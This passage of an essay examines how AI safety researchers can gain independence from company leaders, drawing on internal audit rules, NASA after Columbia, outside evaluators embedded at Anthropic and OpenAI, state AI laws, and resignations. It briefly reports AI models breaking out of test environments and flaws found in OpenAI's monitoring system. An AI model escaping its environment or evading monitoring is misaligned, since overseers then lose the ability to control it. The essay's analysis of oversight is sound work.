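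Amodei has also kept his freedom to decide differently next time. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Before that version came out, Shah, the head of safety at a rival, thought Anthropic had been right to weaken earlier promises, since the best safety measures change as research advances. But he agreed with Anthropic's critics that a company will drop a public commitment if it wants to. The staff who warned Amodei in 2025 were therefore relying more on his judgement than on the policy.

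There is less evidence that Google's leaders act on warnings from their safety staff. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, spent months arguing against the company's position and tried to enlist Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Turner resigned in June. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal. The dispute was about ethics, not a research result, and Google was entitled to disagree with its staff. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products.

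Hassabis may not have been able to stop the deal even if he had wanted to. He was chief executive of the laboratory, under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In August 2026 Hassabis became chairman and handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Dean left the company at the same time. Three engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Google denied that power was moving to its California headquarters and said that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research. It is too early to tell whether that includes research that Pichai does not want.

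## What can reduce dependence on a single sponsor?

Safety staff at Anthropic rely heavily on Amodei's judgement. Organisations have tried to reduce this kind of dependence by giving researchers a second boss, a separate budget, more backers or outside reviewers. Some states have passed laws that help a little, and some researchers have left.

### A second boss

Under dual reporting, the invented food company's nutrition unit would still take daily instructions from the chief scientific officer, but it would also report its findings to a committee of the board. She could not dismiss the unit's head without the directors' agreement.

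Internal auditors have used this arrangement for decades. The profession's current rules, the Global Internal Audit Standards, took effect in January 2025. They require a head of audit to confirm to the board at least once a year that the department is independent, and to report any interference with that independence. The head of audit must also tell the board if the department lacks the money or staff for its work, or if executives have accepted a risk that seems too great for the company.

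The Standards expect the board to approve the appointment and removal of the head of audit, and to meet that person without executives present. They expect the board only to give senior management its views on the head of audit's pay and performance reviews. An executive who cannot dismiss the head of audit may therefore still decide her bonus. The auditors' institute also has no power over directors. If a board refuses these conditions, the head of audit can explain the consequences and record the disagreement, but cannot make the board comply.

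*Serving Two Masters* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2010) surveyed heads of audit at 134 large American companies. Where the board's audit committee had more control than management over reporting, dismissal and budgets, auditors spent more of their budget checking the company's internal controls. This suggests that a second boss can change which topics get studied. But directors who worry about controls may both take more control of the auditors and ask for more of this work. The survey also did not measure whether auditors reported what they found.

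In an experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), 172 experienced internal auditors judged the risk of fraud in a hypothetical company. Those who were to report to the audit committee gave lower estimates than those who were to report to management, because they saw more personal danger in taking a high estimate to the committee. Telling the board about a problem can look like an accusation, while telling a manager gives him a chance to fix it quietly. Neither study isolates the effect of control over hiring and pay, so it remains uncertain whether that control makes auditors more willing to report.

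Managers don't always listen to independent auditors either. Sarens and Nuijten (2016), in *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, examined 11 software projects that continued despite an auditor's warning. Some managers didn't take in the warning, some ignored it and others overruled it. The auditors chose the cases and gave the only accounts of them, so some managers may have had better reasons than the study could record.

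Dual reporting also fails when the directors want a finding changed, and some heads of audit named their own boards as a source of pressure. In addition, no professional body has written comparable rules for AI safety researchers, so a researcher who insists on seeing the board may seem difficult because they can't point to a standard as an auditor can.

### A separate budget at NASA

Access to the board does not give a research group money or the power to delay a launch. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, investigators recommended that NASA give its engineers both.

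A piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. James, the intern who had to show that his employer's platform was losing money by causing harm, faced a similar burden. The Board also objected that NASA's safety staff were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check.

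The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set engineering standards, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this plan, a shuttle manager could not cut the authority's funding or avoid an investigation by calling a foam strike routine.

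NASA put its chief engineer in charge of the new authority and made individual engineers responsible for particular technical subjects. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it replaced this system with one that runs largely through the directors of its regional centres. NASA's rules still require technical authorities to have funding independent of the programmes they check, and they include a formal procedure for dissent. But centre directors also want work for their staff, and much of it comes from the same programmes.

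The authorities' independence was soon tested publicly. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could still break off its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and landed safely.

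Even if the chance of disaster had been one in 50, the shuttle would have landed safely 98% of the time, so the landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But in 2006 the objections reached the person making the decision, whereas in 2003 the engineers' worries had lost force as they passed up through management. Everyone also knew that Griffin had taken the risk himself. A separate authority can make it harder for managers to say they didn't know about a risk, even when it can't stop them from taking it.

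The same design would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team keep its share of chips. But it would not have kept the team together after both its leaders resigned, and a chief executive who can create such a budget can usually abolish it.

### Several backers in place of one

NASA's technical authorities still ultimately depended on one administrator. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter studied how some American government agencies between 1862 and 1928 got their way even when presidents or Congress disagreed. He found that these agencies had built a reputation for doing something useful that nobody else could do as well, and had supporters in many groups. Because these supporters had little else in common, politicians could not dismiss an agency as a tool of one party or industry.

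One of his examples is the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture. Its chief, Harvey Wiley, tested food preservatives by feeding them to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "Poison Squad". He won the support of women's clubs, state food officials, doctors, and manufacturers who wanted to get rid of competitors' cheaper, adulterated products. In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act and gave his bureau the job of enforcing it.

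This support did not protect all of Wiley's findings. In 1908 he told President Theodore Roosevelt that the sweetener saccharin was harmful. Roosevelt had protected Sims's gunnery reports, which embarrassed other people, but he took saccharin himself on his doctor's advice, and he was furious. He appointed a board of outside scientists to review Wiley's work, chaired by Ira Remsen, who had helped discover saccharin. The board decided that sodium benzoate, one of the preservatives Wiley opposed, was harmless in small amounts. Wiley resigned in 1912 after years of such disputes.

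But Wiley may have been wrong about saccharin and sodium benzoate, since regulators still allow both in food. Popular support can protect a mistaken researcher as easily as a correct one, so it is no substitute for having other scientists check the work. Roosevelt could, though, have chosen a more neutral chairman for the board that reviewed Wiley's work.

Carpenter's evidence is stronger because he also studied the Department of the Interior, which did not gain comparable autonomy. But a government agency can appeal to voters and Congress, while a corporate team with confidential data has to find most of its backers inside the company, perhaps in legal, security and customer service.

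A group is less likely to lose all its support if it has several backers. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, and they leave independently, having three backers instead of one cuts the chance of losing them all that year from 20% to 0.8%. But departures are often connected, which makes the risk higher. When Musk bought Twitter, its ethics team lost all of its senior support within days.

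Having several backers helps when any one of them can keep the group going or release its work. But if each of them can block publication, their objections add up, as they do when many departments review a draft, and this can make the group more cautious.

### Outside evaluators

Backers inside a company also share an employer and may all want to protect it. Outside evaluators do not have that problem, but the company decides what they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators of advanced AI often get limited access to models, little information and little time. They add that the European Union's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

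In September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, although Anthropic had recently become more open.

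Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The evaluators have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or model architectures, the internal designs that Anthropic most fears will leak. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectures after internal approval when the need is great enough.

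Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in a few categories that the two defined in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly, provided it does not reveal the redacted text.

This last right matters because a reader who knows that a passage is missing, and that the evaluator objected, can discount the company's reassurances or ask a regulator to look into it. A redaction that nobody may mention hardly changes *q*, the chance in the release rule that a buried finding would come out anyway. Letting the evaluator complain about redactions raises it.

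OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research had much tighter terms. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, before Altman made his promise, but became public only on 22 October. Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that each nonprofit sent one researcher. Both could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI computers that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities they found in its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

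On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than the pilot's. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

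| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Size | Six people | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months |
| What the public gets | METR's assessments | A broad summary | Two reports |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
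| Whether evaluators can discuss removals | Yes, and can dispute them | Not independently | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

Apollo has less freedom when it talks to employees. It can publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Such an employee who wanted to describe a study that managers had stopped would therefore have to let those managers know first.

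The other agreements are also narrow. METR will examine misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which is useful but closer to consulting. None of the four has access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. thezvi points out that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and concludes that Altman has not kept his promise.

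OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for evaluators who work inside companies, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. That is a fair defence of starting small, although Anthropic had agreed to broader terms a month earlier. OpenAI also says that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

These arrangements need to protect employees as well as evaluators. According to Mint, Korbak complained inside OpenAI before his dismissal that METR would not get enough access, and he now wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors.

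The evaluators also have interests of their own. Anthropic says they should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Clubic reports that METR takes no money from the large developers but gets free access to their models. METR reports in its list of updates that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt METR's independence because it comes from the same AI safety movement as many people at Anthropic. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly, but thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually do so instead.

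Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that an AI company can choose its evaluators and ask them to leave, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. An evaluator who wants to come back therefore has some reason to soften their criticism.

There is reasonable evidence that these arrangements expose problems. Anthropic found a fourth break-in by its models while it was collecting records for METR, and METR has since published criticism that the company is unlikely to have welcomed. But finding problems does not oblige anyone to fix them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

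Even full access would leave some questions unanswered. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk too readily about "verifying" the safety of AI when researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. An evaluator can check whether a company ran a test and reported it honestly, but may not know whether passing the test is good evidence of safety. This is a good reason to publish the evidence along with the verdict, so that others can disagree.

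### What the law protects

A company cannot opt out of a law the way it can end a voluntary agreement with an evaluator. Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws gives a researcher the right to publish a finding.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to protecting researchers. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the law's requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an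 anonymous internal channel and pass the reports to directors and officers every quarter.

These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They would not cover an economist who predicted huge job losses or a psychologist who found that a chatbot made teenagers anxious. The law would also do little for a safety researcher who wanted to publish an alarming result in a journal, because journals are not on the list of recipients she can report to.

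Under SB 53, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring might have been protected from punishment if the danger they described was serious enough, but the law would not have made the executives listen. It also does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to, so it probably would not cover Korbak's conversations with METR.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The Act has no whistleblower rules like California's, but New York's general employment law protects people who report lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public health or safety.

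Incident reporting mostly covers things that have already gone wrong. If a model escapes its test environment and causes serious harm, the company must tell the state. If a researcher calculates that the next model will probably escape, there is no incident to report yet, even though the problem is easier to deal with at that stage.

A law can require companies to disclose research before anyone is hurt, as 3M had to do with Hansen's measurements. SB 53 imposes a narrower duty. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and it bars all developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks. A company can still decide what goes into a summary, as 3M did with its letters.

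Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits could reveal that a company had ignored its own researchers, particularly if the auditors can read internal reports and interview staff. But if auditors mainly check whether a company follows a safety framework it wrote itself, the audits won't help research groups whose subject isn't in the framework.

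These laws may not last in their present form. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that had some good provisions but, according to critics cited by thezvi, would override significant parts of state law. For now the states are willing to go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general accused the company of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

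### Leaving, and staying to argue

Researchers who think none of this is enough can resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a failing organisation into "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining to try to change it). Loyalty makes people try voice for longer before they leave. He noticed that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained most, tend to leave first.

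On 8 October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the brother of Google's former research manager Samy Bengio, published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He addressed it to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned them about motivated reasoning, writing that because he wanted to continue the work he loved, he had told himself for years that any catastrophic risk was remote.

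The letter was partly a recruitment appeal. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in people leaving, but the funding also answers the objection that safety researchers have nowhere else to go.

Hirschman offers some support for Bengio's suspicion of people who stay. He discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues tolerated their doubts, which let the dissenters feel honest and everyone else feel open-minded while the war went on. Each dissenter could tell himself that the policy would be even worse without him. An AI company could similarly tolerate a safety team because its objections are predictable and never stop a launch.

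Bengio conceded that there are reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Nobody outside Anthropic could have given Amodei the warning that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Outside evaluators also need honest people inside to tell them where to look. If the most worried researchers all resigned, the companies would probably continue with less worried ones.

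Employees can also speak up as a group. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed it, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Endorsing a letter commits a company to very little, but two months later Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself.

Employees who speak up have more influence when they might leave. The most effective example at an AI company is probably the 2023 letter in which OpenAI staff threatened to quit, which helped bring Altman back. A safety team alone cannot make as strong a threat, because a company can launch a product more easily without its safety researchers than without its engineers. Bengio's call would therefore have more effect if many people acted on it at once, or if engineers joined them, than if a few safety researchers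 resigned each month.

Gradual departures could leave the remaining staff worse off. If 10 people in a team of 30 would object to a reckless launch and eight of them resign, only two of the remaining 22 are objectors, and each has much more reason to keep quiet. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI during the departures that Kokotajlo described in 2024.

But a public resignation can also embolden people who stay. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, key staff still there publicly endorsed his view (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His departure seems to have shown them that many colleagues agreed, and that they could say so. The dismissals at OpenAI three weeks later reportedly had the opposite effect.

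Some researchers have left without giving up their influence. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety. At METR he can still examine AI companies' safety work, and Anthropic no longer decides his pay. However, METR still needs Anthropic's consent to get access to the company.
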